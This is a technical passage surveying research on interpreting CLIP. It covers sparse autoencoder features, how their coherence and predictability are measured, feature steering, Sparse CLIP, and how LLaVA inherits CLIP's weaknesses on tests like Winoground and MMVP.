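The sparsity penalty is needed because a dictionary with more directions than dimensions can reconstruct the same vector in many ways. In the example above, A + B + C = 0, so adding the same amount of all three changes nothing. These are some ways to describe the vector (2, 0), with λ = 0.1:

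| Activations of A, B, C | Reconstruction | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 1 | (2, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2, 0, 0 | (2, 0) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1.95, 0, 0 | (1.95, 0) | 0.0025 | 0.195 | 0.1975 |

The penalty favours the description that uses A alone, but it also makes the activation slightly too small. With only A active, the loss is (2 − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = 2 − λ/2. Zaigrajew and colleagues list this shrinkage as a drawback of the penalty. A TopK SAE avoids it by keeping the K largest activations and setting the rest to zero, but an image of a plain wall then gets as many features as an image of a crowded street. BatchTopK sets the limit for a whole batch of inputs, so a complex image can use more features than a simple one.

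Sparsity can also distort what features mean. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* shows this in a 2025 experiment with artificial data, in which some concepts are special cases of others. In a standard SAE, the feature for the general concept stopped activating when a feature for a special case was active. Similarly, a "dog" feature might not activate for dalmatians because a "dalmatian" feature already covers them.

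Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, are designed to prevent this. They reconstruct the input several times, first from a small group of features and then from larger groups that contain the small one, so the small group has to cover general concepts by itself. Zaigrajew and colleagues applied this design to CLIP and reached a cosine similarity of 0.99 between the original and reconstructed vectors, with 80% sparsity. They matched over 120 features to named concepts and used them to search for similar images and to look for bias in a model that classifies faces.

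### SpLiCE uses words as its dictionary

An SAE learns its directions first, and researchers have to work out their meaning afterwards. SpLiCE, introduced in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024), starts from meanings instead. Its dictionary D contains CLIP's text vectors for a fixed list of words. For an image vector a, it looks for word weights c that minimise

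$$\|a-Dc\|^2+\lambda\|c\|_1,\qquad c\ge 0$$

SpLiCE produces a short list of words with positive weights. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) gives the same form, apart from the constraint that weights cannot be negative, and classes SpLiCE as a way to explain CLIP's vectors rather than as a classifier. SpLiCE doesn't require training an SAE, but the computer has to solve for the weights separately for every image.

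The method supplies the words, but those words also limit what it can find. Suppose the dictionary in the two-neuron example lacks C, and an image contains twice as much A as C. Its vector is 2A + C = (1.5, −0.87). The best description without a penalty is 1.5 times A and no B. This description omits C, and only the reconstruction error shows that something is missing.

The modality gap is also a problem, because text and image directions for the same concept match only partly even after centring. A sum of word vectors may therefore fit an image's embedding poorly even when every word is right. A learned dictionary can match the image directions and include concepts with no common name, but people or models then have to label its features.

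### The first features found in CLIP

In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) credit Hugo Fry and Gytis Daujotas with exploring how SAEs could extract features from CLIP's image encoder. Fry and Daujotas published their studies on the forum LessWrong in 2024.

In *Interpreting and Steering Features in Images*, Daujotas (2024) trained an SAE on the 1,280-dimensional vectors that a large OpenCLIP model produced for 1.4 million ImageNet images. The SAE had 163,840 features, of which about 58,000 (35%) activated for at least one image. It explained 88% of the variance in the vectors.

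Some features corresponded to dog breeds, times of day, emotions or two of something. Many of the most active ones represented image borders, compression artefacts and small differences in light, which someone inspecting only selected features could easily miss.

To see what a feature does, Daujotas changed its activation, decoded the result into a new CLIP vector, and gave that to Kandinsky 2.2, a model that generates images from CLIP vectors. He added back the part of the original vector that the SAE had failed to reconstruct, because leaving it out made the pictures worse. He also applied each feature to the same template picture. A reviewer judged the change clearly visible for 88% of 200 randomly chosen features. The language model Gemini wrote labels based on each feature's top images and the altered template, and the reviewer rated 63% of 200 randomly chosen labels as good or great.

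Joseph and colleagues trained SAEs on every layer of the residual stream in CLIP's ViT-B/32, with 49,152 features each. A typical image patch activated 300 to 700 features in one of their SAEs, compared with 20 to 50 for a word fragment in SAEs trained on GPT-2, a language model. Images may need more concepts than words do, but the count also depends on the strength of the sparsity penalty, so a comparison between separately trained SAEs is only rough. Patches near the centre of the image activated more features than patches at the edge. The class token activated few features in early layers and many more from about the middle of the network.

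Using fewer features makes an explanation shorter but less complete. Pach and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, measured this tradeoff in ViT-L/14. Their SAE explained 31.3% of the variance with one active feature per image, 66.8% with 20, and 74.9% with 50.

Other ways of learning a dictionary may do better than SAEs. *Finding monosemantic subspaces and human compatible interpretations in vision transformers* adapted an older algorithm, K-SVD, to CLIP vectors and recovered about two thirds of the signal, compared with one sixth for an SAE. But that SAE did much worse than the ones by Daujotas and by Pach and colleagues, so the gap may be due more to how it was trained than to a weakness of SAEs in general.

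### Separate features for images and text

In *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-Language Model Embedding Spaces*, Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) found that most features of SAEs trained on both images and text activated almost only for one or the other, even though CLIP compares the two. A shared feature would activate for both photographs of dogs and the word "dog", for example. The paper describes the connections between related image and text features as cross-modal bridges.

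Because of the geometry of the shared space, the SAE's loss favours splitting a concept into separate image and text directions. Schrodi and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.39 between a concept's image and text directions. At that cosine, a single direction halfway between the two captures about 70% of the squared length of either one. Two separate directions capture all of it, and only one has to be active at a time because each input is either an image or a text.

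In practice, the split means that changing a text feature may have little effect on images. *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders* (2026) raises this problem for search and generation, and proposes a different sparsity rule to encourage shared features. CLIP can connect images with text despite the split, because its score depends on the dot product of two vectors, and two features with different directions can both contribute to it.

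### How much of the image a feature depends on

A feature labeled "dog" could be responding to a patch of fur or to the whole animal. Ro and colleagues measured this with the same shifted crops they used to study outlier patches, taking the five images that activated each feature most. A feature that depends only on local detail should activate in the same places where the two crops overlap.

They measured how far the feature's activation moved between the two crops and divided that distance by the diagonal of the shared area. In ViT-L/14, the shared area is 15 patches wide and its diagonal is about 21 patches. A feature whose whole activation moved by five patches would score 0.24, and one that stayed in place would score zero.

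Most features in three CLIP models had low scores, but the distribution also had separate peaks at high scores. When Ro and colleagues removed one group or the other from CLIP's vectors, they found that the low-scoring features mainly carried fine spatial detail and the high-scoring ones carried information about the scene as a whole.

A map of where a high-scoring feature activates is therefore a poor guide to what in the image caused the activation. This especially affects methods that label a feature by cropping out its most active patches.

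### Do a feature's images look alike?

Researchers often introduce SAE features by showing their top images, which makes it easy to pick good examples. Pach and colleagues proposed a monosemanticity score to measure coherence across all features. They calculate it as follows:

1. Run N images through CLIP and the SAE, and rescale the feature's activations so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1.
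2. Compute the cosine similarity $s_{nm}$ of every pair of images, using vectors from DINOv2 instead of CLIP.
3. Average the similarities, giving each pair a weight equal to the product of its two rescaled activations $\tilde a_n$ and $\tilde a_m$.

Their formula is

$$\mathrm{MS}=\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{n\ne m}\tilde a_n\,\tilde a_m\,s_{nm}$$

Suppose a feature has rescaled activations of 1, 1 and 0 on three images, and the two active images have a similarity of 0.9. A weighted average gives 0.9, because only that pair has any weight. The formula gives 0.3, because it divides by the number of pairs, which is three. Pach and colleagues report scores of up to 1.00, so they seem to have used the weighted average.

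The best original neuron in each CLIP layer tested scored 0.01. In an SAE with as many features as the layer had neurons, the best feature scored between 0.57 and 0.86, depending on the layer and the type of SAE. With 64 times as many features, the best score reached 1.00. At equal width, about 90% of the SAE's features, not just the best one, scored higher than the original neurons.

Part of this advantage may come from how the score is calculated. An original neuron has some activation on every image, so nearly all pairs count towards its score, including pairs of unrelated images. A neuron could therefore score close to zero even if its top images are very coherent. An SAE feature is zero for most images, so those images don't count towards its score.

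Pach and colleagues also compared the score with human judgement. They showed people the top 16 images for each of two neurons and asked which set's images looked more alike and more focused on one thing. The study had 71 participants and 1,000 questions, each answered by three people. The majority agreed with the score 79% of the time. Agreement was 93.5% when the two neurons' scores were far apart, but only 55.7%, close to chance, when they differed by less than 0.1. The score is therefore good at separating clearly coherent features from incoherent ones, at least judging by their top images.

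Features look less coherent when weaker activations count too. Qin and colleagues measured clarity, the average similarity of all images that activate a feature above a very low threshold, regardless of how strongly. On ImageNet, average clarity was 0.519 for an SAE from Joseph's group and 0.521 for one from Daujotas, compared with a baseline of 0.485 for the whole dataset. On a sample of web images, the two SAEs scored 0.509 and 0.450, compared with a baseline of 0.422.

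Qin and colleagues also found that Daujotas's SAE had more than 10,000 active features per image, far more than the 1,280 numbers it was supposed to explain. Many of these activations may be tiny, but a list of the top few features would leave out most of the active ones.

### Can a description predict when a feature activates?

A description of a feature is more useful if it also covers images that nobody looked at when writing it. Chiaburu and colleagues tested this by adapting a method from research on language models:

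1. Train an SAE on the patch vectors of an image encoder.
2. Divide each image into a 4 × 4 grid and have a model write a caption for every cell.
3. Show a language model the captions and activations for five of a feature's top images, and ask it what the feature responds to.
4. Have a language model use this description to predict the activation in every cell of ten other images, of which five activate the feature strongly and five are random.
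5. Compute the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

A score of 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means none. As a control, the researchers shuffled the captions, and one SAE's score fell from 0.35 to about −0.01.

Three types of SAE, trained on three encoders (DINOv2, a standard vision transformer and SigLIP) and three datasets, reconstructed the vectors well, explaining 89% to 99% of the variance, but the average prediction score ranged from only 0.02 to 0.43. An SAE can therefore reconstruct vectors well even when its features are hard to describe.

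The prediction scores also disagreed with the monosemanticity score. These are averages over the nine combinations of encoder and dataset:

| Type of SAE | Share of features active | Monosemanticity score | Prediction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with sparsity penalty | 50% | 0.040 | 0.26 |
| TopK | 20% | 0.022 | 0.08 |
| Matching pursuit (adds features one at a time) | 0.8% | 0.006 | 0.35 |

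The matching-pursuit SAEs had the most predictable features but the lowest monosemanticity scores. Chiaburu and colleagues compared seven measures, including sparsity, reconstruction and the overlap between directions. They conclude that standard measures of interpretability do not correlate with one another or with the prediction score, though their results contain three exceptions, all among measures of sparsity and of the dictionary's structure. In one of these, the sparser SAEs had more overlap between their directions, contrary to what the linear representation hypothesis would suggest.

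This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on a single measure, but it does not show that SAE features are meaningless. In two of the three types of SAE, a fifth or half of all features were active at once, which is hardly sparse. The very low monosemanticity scores may also depend on how the researchers calculated them. For every encoder and dataset, the score fell as the SAE became sparser, as it would if they divided by the number of image pairs instead of the total weight. The correlations compare averages for 27 SAEs, so we can't tell from them whether the more coherent features within one SAE are also the more predictable ones.

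Captions leave out visual detail, and errors by the captioning model or the language model lower the prediction score even if the feature is clear. Chiaburu and colleagues checked the score against ratings from 16 people, but for only two features, which responded to branches and water. Across 14 images, the correlation between the language model's scores and people's was 0.62, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87. None of the encoders was CLIP, although one, SigLIP, is closely related.

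Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, used an easier test that resembles the one Zimmermann and colleagues gave to people. A language model that can read images saw an explanation of a feature and had to choose which of two new images activated it more. The images in each pair looked similar to the encoder but differed strongly in how much they activated the feature. These are the results for SigLIP 2, where guessing would give 50%:

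| Explanation | Bird species (NABirds) | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Text description | 59.8% | 71.1% |
| Top images | 61.0% | 71.8% |
| Top images and images with low activation | 67.9% | 73.5% |
| The same, plus edited images | 69.2% | 73.9% |

Gu and colleagues scale a feature's activation in the most relevant patches and use a decoder to turn the changed vectors back into an image. The edited images show what changes when the feature gets stronger or weaker. This helps when two features activate in the same places, for example when one represents the presence of a pattern and the other its density. But the gain was small, and images with low activation helped more.

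The accuracies are well above chance, so the features have meanings that carry over to new images. But text was the weakest explanation in all these tests, so a short label leaves out much of what determines a feature's activation. The test excluded features that were active on more than 0.1% of images or mostly in the background, and these may be harder to explain.

Chiaburu and colleagues cite several studies from 2025 and 2026 that found SAE features fragile or unreliable. They favour testing features against concepts people have already annotated, as Klotz and colleagues did in 2026 with labelled bird photographs and everyday scenes. Unlike a coherence score, such a test has a correct answer, but it misses real features for concepts the annotators didn't label.

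### Does CLIP use the features?

Researchers test whether a feature affects CLIP's output by changing the feature and measuring the result. Joseph and colleagues set one feature at a time to a fixed value in all patches and recorded how CLIP's probabilities for 5,000 words changed. Their steerability score is the sum of the squared changes. If a feature moves all the probability equally to n words, the score is about 1/n, or about 1 for one word and 0.1 for ten.

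In the last layer, 1,322 of the 12,000 features tested (11%) scored above 0.1. About 100 moved nearly all the probability to one word, such as "dragon". Other features had little effect or spread the probability over hundreds of words.

A quarter of the SAE's features gave access to about 550 of the 5,000 words, while a quarter of the layer's original neurons gave access to about 50. Joseph and colleagues conclude that features provide much better control. But the SAE has 64 times as many features (49,152) as the residual stream has neurons (768), so the neurons gave access to more words relative to their number.

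The experiment also used a strength of 150, chosen because larger values had no further effect. A direction pushed this far may have different effects than it does in an ordinary image. Removing a feature at its natural strength is a better test of whether CLIP depends on it.

Joseph and colleagues removed SAE features that were more active on images with an unwanted attribute, such as blond hair in a task about gender. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, this raised accuracy for the worst-performing group from 77.8% to 81.1% in the best layers. Removing original neurons selected in the same way raised it to at most 78.9%. These accuracies are consistent with a group of 180 images, in which case removing SAE features led to six more correct classifications.

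On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 22.4% to 24.6% in the best layer and did not change in seven of the 12 layers. It reached 36.6% when the researchers allowed accuracy in other groups to fall by up to four points. Gandelsman and colleagues had raised it much more by removing attention heads, though they used other CLIP models that started with higher accuracy.

The results for typographic attacks are clearer. Joseph and colleagues removed 495 features, about 1% of the dictionary, that were more active when an image had a word written on it:

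| Defence | RTA-100 | PAINT | Materzyńska and colleagues' photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 63% | 54% |
| Defense-Prefix | 73% | 66% | 83% |
| SAE features removed | 72% | 67% | 79% |
| Both | 73% | 67% | 88% |

ImageNet accuracy fell by 0.7 points. The method alone beat Defense-Prefix on only one of the three datasets. But its gains over no defence are good evidence that CLIP relies on these features, at least as a group, when it reads text in images.

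Changing features in CLIP's image encoder can also change what a connected language model writes. Pach and colleagues inserted an SAE between CLIP and the language model in LLaVA, a generative vision-language model. They gave LLaVA a white image and asked for a love poem. Raising a "pencil" feature in every image patch made the poem mention pencils, and raising it further made the poem only about pencils. Setting a "knife" feature to a negative value made LLaVA leave the knives out of its description of a cutting board but still mention the strawberries.

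To test this on more features, they asked LLaVA to describe an image in one word and measured the CLIP similarity between that word and the steered feature's top images. With a white image and 1,000 features, steering raised the similarity from 0.212 to 0.259. Random pairs of images and class names scored 0.185 and correct pairs scored 0.283, so steering moved the answer from about 28% to 76% of the way between a random and a correct name. Another test with ten features and 1,000 ImageNet photographs gave a similar result.

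SAE features can also improve CLIP's accuracy. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) used them to steer the class token. With ViT-L/14, this raised zero-shot accuracy on all three datasets tested, though by less than with ViT-B/16. The paper trained a separate SAE for each dataset, so some of the gain may come from adapting CLIP to the kind of images it contains.

Such practical uses support SAEs indirectly, because a dictionary can be helpful even if researchers can't agree on how to measure its interpretability. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (Morelli, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) gives another example. Ordinary fine-tuning preserved only 19% of CLIP's original SAE features, so the researchers penalised the model during training for activating features that had been inactive on the same image in the original model. The resulting models matched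 or exceeded the best existing methods on ImageNet and on unusual versions of its images.

But Morelli and colleagues acknowledge that a simple penalty on any change to CLIP's vectors already achieves most of this robustness. The features give more control over what changes, but they can do this even if CLIP doesn't use them. SAEs also describe only one layer at a time. To follow computation across layers, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, replaced CLIP's MLP blocks with transcoders, which are sparse networks trained to imitate the blocks.

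### Training CLIP to be sparse

An SAE approximates a finished model, so its features may differ from those the model uses. Qin and colleagues avoid this problem by making CLIP's own output sparse. Their Sparse CLIP adds a ReLU after the final projection and makes the shared space 72 times larger, from 768 to 55,296 dimensions. It keeps the same contrastive loss and has no decoder or reconstruction loss.

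These changes lead to sparse vectors because ReLU makes every number zero or positive. The cosine between two such vectors is therefore never negative, and it is zero only if they share no active features. Training lowers the cosines of mismatched pairs, which encourages different subjects to use different features. Qin and colleagues also tried a sparsity penalty and a TopK rule, but these made the vectors sparse too early and lowered accuracy. Lowering the cap on the temperature multiplier also made the vectors sparser, though the researchers cannot fully explain why.

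They trained a ViT-L/14 on 2.2 billion image-text pairs and compared it with an ordinary CLIP model trained on the same data:

| Test | Ordinary CLIP | Sparse CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Share of output numbers active | 100% | 0.66% |
| ImageNet | 78.0% | 77.1% |
| Average of six general classification tests, including ImageNet | 75.1% | 75.6% |
| Average of six fine-grained classification tests | 80.4% | 81.0% |
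| Finding the right caption for an image (COCO) | 62.7% | 59.9% |
| Finding the right image for a caption (COCO) | 45.5% | 43.7% |

Sparsity did little harm to classification but more to retrieval. Qin and colleagues suggest that the sparse model mostly encodes the main subject of an image, while COCO captions often mention several subjects. The larger projection adds 14% to the image encoder's weights, so the gains may come from the extra weights rather than sparsity. For comparison, replacing the last-layer class token in OpenAI's ViT-B/32 with an SAE's reconstruction lowered ImageNet accuracy from 68.8% to 67.5%.

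Clarity on ImageNet was 0.549, higher than for the two SAEs but not far above the baseline of 0.485. A sparser version reached 0.559, with slightly lower accuracy. Most of this version's features activated for both images and text, unlike those of SAEs trained on an ordinary CLIP model. This was already true after 1% of training, so the features did not start out separate and merge later. Some features changed meaning completely during training. One responded first to goatees, then to the actor Ryan Gosling, and finally to the footballer David Beckham.

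Because the features are shared, researchers can use words to find the ones to change. Qin and colleagues connected the sparser version to a language model and tested it on 50,000 ImageNet images. They switched off the features most active for the true class name and raised those for another, randomly chosen class. The model's descriptions moved away from the true class and towards the new one. Changing one or two features worked well, but changing more of them at high strength often produced abnormally long, garbled answers.

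The features in Sparse CLIP clearly affect the score, because the dot product of an image and a text is a sum over the features active in both. People still have to find out what each feature means, using the same tests of coherence and prediction. Qin and colleagues caution that their findings about these features do not directly transfer to ordinary CLIP models, which may organise the same knowledge differently.

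## How do generative models use CLIP, and which of its faults do they inherit?

Many generative vision-language models use CLIP's image encoder to turn a picture into vectors that a language model can process alongside words. These models usually keep one vector per image patch and discard the single vector for the whole image, which CLIP learned to match with captions. They share some of CLIP's weaknesses, such as confusing left with right. But the best-known tests of these weaknesses use the whole-image vector, so we can't tell from them how many of a generative model's errors come from CLIP.

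### From scoring captions to writing them

CLIP can score a caption but can't write one. Writing requires a probability for each next word, given the image and the words so far. For an image x and a caption with words $y_1,\dots,y_L$, training raises

$$\log p(y\mid x)=\sum_{l=1}^{L}\log p(y_l\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{l-1})$$

Language models already predict each word from the words before it. To process an image, they only need it as a sequence of vectors, each the same length as a word vector.

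*Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models* (Tsimpoukelli, Menick and colleagues, 2021) describes Frozen, a DeepMind system that connected an image encoder to a language model without using CLIP. The encoder, a ResNet, started from random weights and learned from about three million captioned images. A linear map turned its pooled output into two vectors, which went in front of the caption in the input to a language model with 7 billion weights. The prediction errors passed back through the language model, but training changed only the encoder and the linear map.

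Frozen scored 29.5% on VQAv2, a collection of questions about photographs, without training on questions. The same system trained with blacked-out images scored 26.2%, so most of Frozen's right answers came from guessing. With four worked examples in the prompt, Frozen scored 38.2% and the blacked-out version scored 33.3%. Training the language model's weights too lowered Frozen's score without examples from 29.5% to 24.0%, probably because the captioned images provided far less data than the text the language model had originally learned from.

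### Linear maps, LLaVA and cross-attention

The trained layers that link an image encoder to a language model are called the connector, and the language model is called the backbone. In *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022) froze the encoder and the backbone and trained only a single matrix as the connector. In one version, they took the 12 × 12 grid of vectors that a CLIP ResNet computes before pooling and mapped each vector to the 4,096 numbers that the backbone, GPT-J, expects for a word. The captions were about as good as those of systems that also trained the encoder or the backbone. The information in CLIP's grid must therefore already be in a form that a language model can use after multiplication by one matrix.

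Merullo and colleagues also tried BEIT, an encoder trained without any text. It conveyed properties such as an animal's size as well as CLIP did, but it was worse at conveying whether the animal was a hippo or an elephant. The number of vectors probably doesn't explain this, because an ImageNet classifier that supplied only two was much better at naming things than BEIT, which supplied 196. Another problem with all such tests is that a language model that has written "the beach" may add "building a sandcastle" because the two often occur together in text, even if the picture doesn't show one.

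*Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) used the same kind of connector to build LLaVA, a chatbot that joins CLIP's ViT-L/14 to Vicuna, an open language model. The first stage of training updated only the connector, using 595,000 image-caption pairs. The second updated the connector and Vicuna together, using 158,000 examples of conversations, descriptions and reasoning about images. GPT-4, which was not given the images, wrote these examples from their captions and the coordinates of the objects in them. CLIP's weights stayed fixed in both stages.

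Other connectors are more elaborate. Flamingo, a 2022 model from DeepMind, adds cross-attention layers to the backbone. Text positions attend to the image vectors in these layers, so the image takes up no positions in the text sequence. A learned gate controls how much of each layer's output enters the residual stream. BLIP-2 has a Q-former, a small transformer that condenses the encoder's output into fewer vectors.

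The simple design also worked well in the group's next model, LLaVA-1.5. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) compared it with InstructBLIP, which has a Q-former pretrained on 129 million image-text pairs. LLaVA-1.5 used 558,000 pairs for the equivalent stage. With 7-billion-weight backbones, LLaVA-1.5 scored 50.0% on questions from visually impaired people, and InstructBLIP scored 34.5%. LLaVA-1.5 also took in larger images and trained its backbone, so the connector explains only part of the difference.

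### An image's path through LLaVA-1.5

LLaVA-1.5 uses the version of CLIP's ViT-L/14 that takes larger images. With the smaller of its two backbones, it processes an image as follows:

1. Make the image square and resize it to 336 × 336 pixels.
2. Divide it into patches 14 pixels wide. Since 336/14 = 24, this gives a 24 × 24 grid of 576 patches. The encoder adds the class token, for 577 positions in all.
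3. Run the encoder and take the vectors that come out of layer 23 of 24.
4. Drop the class token. This leaves 576 vectors of 1,024 numbers each.
5. Pass each vector separately through a two-layer MLP, which turns it into a vector of 4,096 numbers, the length of the backbone's word vectors.
6. Put the 576 results, called visual tokens, into the sequence with the vectors for the user's words. The backbone then writes its answer one word fragment at a time.

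For patch vector $z_i$, the connector in step 5 computes

$$h_i=W_2\,\mathrm{GELU}(W_1z_i+b_1)+b_2$$

where GELU is a fixed non-linear function. These weights number about 21 million. Replacing LLaVA's single matrix with this MLP improved results only a little, for example from 46.8% to 47.3% on GQA, another set of questions about images.

The documentation for Hugging Face's *LLaVa*, a widely used implementation, confirms that its default settings, which closely match LLaVA-1.5 7B, select the second-to-last layer and 576 vectors per image. Liu and colleagues had compared the last two layers in the first LLaVA on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions. The second-to-last layer gave 90.92% accuracy and the last gave 89.96%. They suggest that the last layer represents more of the whole image and less local detail. This is weak evidence, because the difference is about 41 of 4,241 questions,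 many of which don't need the picture.

CLIP's structure suggests a stronger reason. *The CLIP Model is Secretly an Image-to-Prompt Converter* (2023) explains that CLIP compares text with a projection of the final class token. CLIP doesn't use the patch vectors from the last layer (layer 24), so training never optimized them to contain anything useful. The patch vectors from layer 23 did affect the loss, because the class token collects information from them in layer 24.

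### What the backbone does not receive

LLaVA-1.5 discards the final layer of CLIP's image encoder, the class token and the projection into the shared space. Its connector to the language model receives 576 patch vectors of 1,024 numbers each, or 589,824 numbers in total, compared with 768 in the image vector that CLIP uses for zero-shot classification.

This limits what the research on CLIP's image vector can tell us about LLaVA. Gandelsman and colleagues described attention heads by what they add to the class token. One of the counting heads they found in a ViT-L/14 is in the last layer, which has no effect on LLaVA's answers. The experiments in which Pach and colleagues made LLaVA write about pencils are more relevant because they changed the patch vectors that go to the connector.

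The image vector and the patch vectors are still related, because everything specific to an image in the class token came from the patches at some layer. But the patches can contain details that never reached the class token, so a failure of the image vector doesn't prove that the patches lack those details. However, CLIP's training shaped the patch vectors only through their effect on the class token, so it did little to preserve details in them that don't help to match captions.

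Most of the computation happens after CLIP. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (Neo, Ong and colleagues, 2024) reports that the language model backbone holds more than 95% of LLaVA 1.5 7B's parameters. A wrong answer can start in the encoder, the connector or the backbone.

### Word order and relations

CLIP's loss does little to make it encode which colour belongs to which object, or which object is on top of which. Thrush, Jiang and colleagues (2022) tested this with *Winoground*, a set of 400 examples, each with two images and two captions. The captions contain the same words in a different order, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants".

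A model earns the text score for an example if it prefers the right caption for both images, and the image score if it prefers the right image for both captions. The group score requires all four choices to be right. Here is an example with invented cosines:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Caption A (true for image 1) | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Caption B (true for image 2) | 0.30 | 0.29 |

Image 1 scores higher with caption A than with caption B, and image 2 scores higher with B than with A, so the model passes the text score. But both captions score higher with image 1 than with image 2, so the model fails the image score and the group score.

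| | Text score | Image score | Group score |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89.5% | 88.5% | 85.5% |
| VinVL | 37.75% | 17.75% | 14.5% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 30.75% | 10.5% | 8.0% |
| Guessing | 25% | 25% | 16.7% |

CLIP's image score is well below chance for the reason the invented cosines illustrate. If two captions have nearly the same text vector, the image that better fits their shared words scores higher for both. Random scores would sometimes favour a different image for each caption.

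CLIP's separate encoders can't be the whole explanation. VinVL lets words and image regions attend to each other, and it did only slightly better, though it also learned from far fewer images. CLIP's text score was 81% on a group of only 26 examples where swapping words or parts of words changes their part of speech, as in "presenting the watch" and "watching the present". It was 23% when the swap changed only a relation between things.

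*Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) cites work by Yuksekgonul and colleagues, among others, as evidence that CLIP treats a text as a bag of words. It also cites Hsieh and colleagues, who call some tests for this "hackable". For instance, if the wrong caption is scrambled or implausible, a model can reject it without using the image. Winoground is less prone to this problem because each caption is right for one image in a pair and wrong for the other.

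*Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) reports an analysis of Winoground in which 19.5% of the examples required complex reasoning and 12.5% had unusual, sometimes barely grammatical text. But even if we removed all 128 of these flawed examples, and all 32 examples that CLIP got fully correct were among the remaining 272, its group score would be only 11.8%, which is still below chance.

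Generative models are harder to test this way because they don't produce a score for how well an image and a caption match. One substitute is the probability a model assigns to a caption given the image. However, the model may assign a higher probability to the more natural sentence regardless of what the image shows.

It is also unclear how much of this fault a generative model inherits. LLaVA processes text with its language model backbone instead of CLIP's text encoder, and language models are much better at word order. But if the image encoder's output doesn't capture which object surrounds which, the backbone can't recover that information. Winoground's scores depend on both encoders, so they can't be used to tell how much each contributes to the fault.

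Liu and colleagues found that LLaVA answered yes when asked whether a fridge contained strawberry-flavoured yogurt, though the fridge contained only yogurt and, separately, strawberries. They suggest that LLaVA sometimes treats an image as a "bag of patches". But the same group later reported that LLaVA tended to answer yes to any yes-or-no question, so the backbone may be the cause.

### Image pairs that CLIP confuses

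*Eyes Wide Shut?* tests only CLIP's image encoder. It searched two large image collections for pairs whose vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2, an encoder trained without text. It calls these CLIP-blind pairs. Its test, MMVP, uses 150 of them and asks about a visible difference in each pair, such as whether a dog faces left or right. A model gets credit only if it answers correctly for both images.

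People answered 95.7% of the individual questions correctly, which would be about 92% of pairs if their mistakes were independent. LLaVA-1.5 got 24.7% of pairs right, slightly below the 25% expected from random answers. Of the models tested, only GPT-4V and Gemini did better than chance, and GPT-4V was still more than 50 percentage points behind people.

The authors grouped the questions into nine visual patterns with GPT-4's help, then made a simpler test for contrastive models, in which the model matches two images with two short descriptions. There were 15 pairs per pattern. These are the numbers of pairs that two encoders matched correctly:

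| Pattern | OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14, 336 pixels | SigLIP, 224 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Orientation and direction | 0 | 4 |
| Position and context | 1 | 3 |
| Text | 1 | 3 |
| Quantity and count | 3 | 6 |
| Colour and appearance | 3 | 10 |
| State and condition | 6 | 8 |
| All nine patterns | 27 of 135 | 51 of 135 |

SigLIP did nearly twice as well overall, but it still failed on most of the pairs. Even a contrastive model with five billion weights matched only 45 of the 135 pairs. *Eyes Wide Shut?* concludes that larger models and more data help with only two patterns, colour and state.

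### How far the errors carry over

LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, which both use CLIP-style encoders, tended to do badly on the same patterns as CLIP, with a correlation above 0.7 for each. With only nine patterns, though, a correlation of 0.7 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.07 to 0.93. Some patterns may also be hard for any model.

Changing the encoder gives more direct evidence. The authors trained versions of LLaVA with CLIP, with DINOv2, and with vectors from both encoders interleaved in the backbone's input:

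| Model | Encoder and image width | MMVP pairs correct | Instruction-following score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | CLIP, 224 pixels | 5.5% | 81.8 |
| LLaVA | CLIP, 336 pixels | 6.0% | 81.4 |
| LLaVA | DINOv2, 224 pixels | 13.4% | 68.5 |
| LLaVA | both, 224 pixels | 16.7% | 82.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | CLIP, 336 pixels | 24.7% | 84.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | both, 224 pixels | 28.0% | 82.7 |

Adding DINOv2 tripled the first LLaVA's score. The extra visual tokens this added don't explain the gain, because the 336-pixel version of LLaVA had even more tokens and scored barely higher. So the choice of encoder causes some of the errors. Using DINOv2 alone made LLaVA much worse at following instructions, which fits the earlier finding that encoders trained without text are harder for a language model to use.

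But the largest improvement in the table came without changing the encoder. At 336 pixels, LLaVA-1.5 scored 18.7 points higher than LLaVA after changes to the connector, the backbone and the training data. This suggests that CLIP's patch vectors contained differences between the paired images that the first LLaVA failed to use. This is tentative, because LLaVA-1.5's score of 24.7% is no better than random answers would get. A model that gives the same answer to both images of a pair scores zero, so some of the increase may come from answers that vary more but aren't better informed. Adding DINOv2 to LLaVA-1.5 helped it answer only five more of the 150 pairs correctly.

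Two vectors with a high cosine can still be told apart. For example, (0.987, 0.158) and (0.987, −0.158) have a cosine of 0.95, but the sign of the second number separates them perfectly. A trained connector could amplify such a small difference even if it read only the image vector. LLaVA reads patch vectors, which may differ more than the image vectors MMVP uses to select its pairs. Calling a pair "CLIP-blind" therefore overstates what the selection shows.

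### Misleading words in the picture

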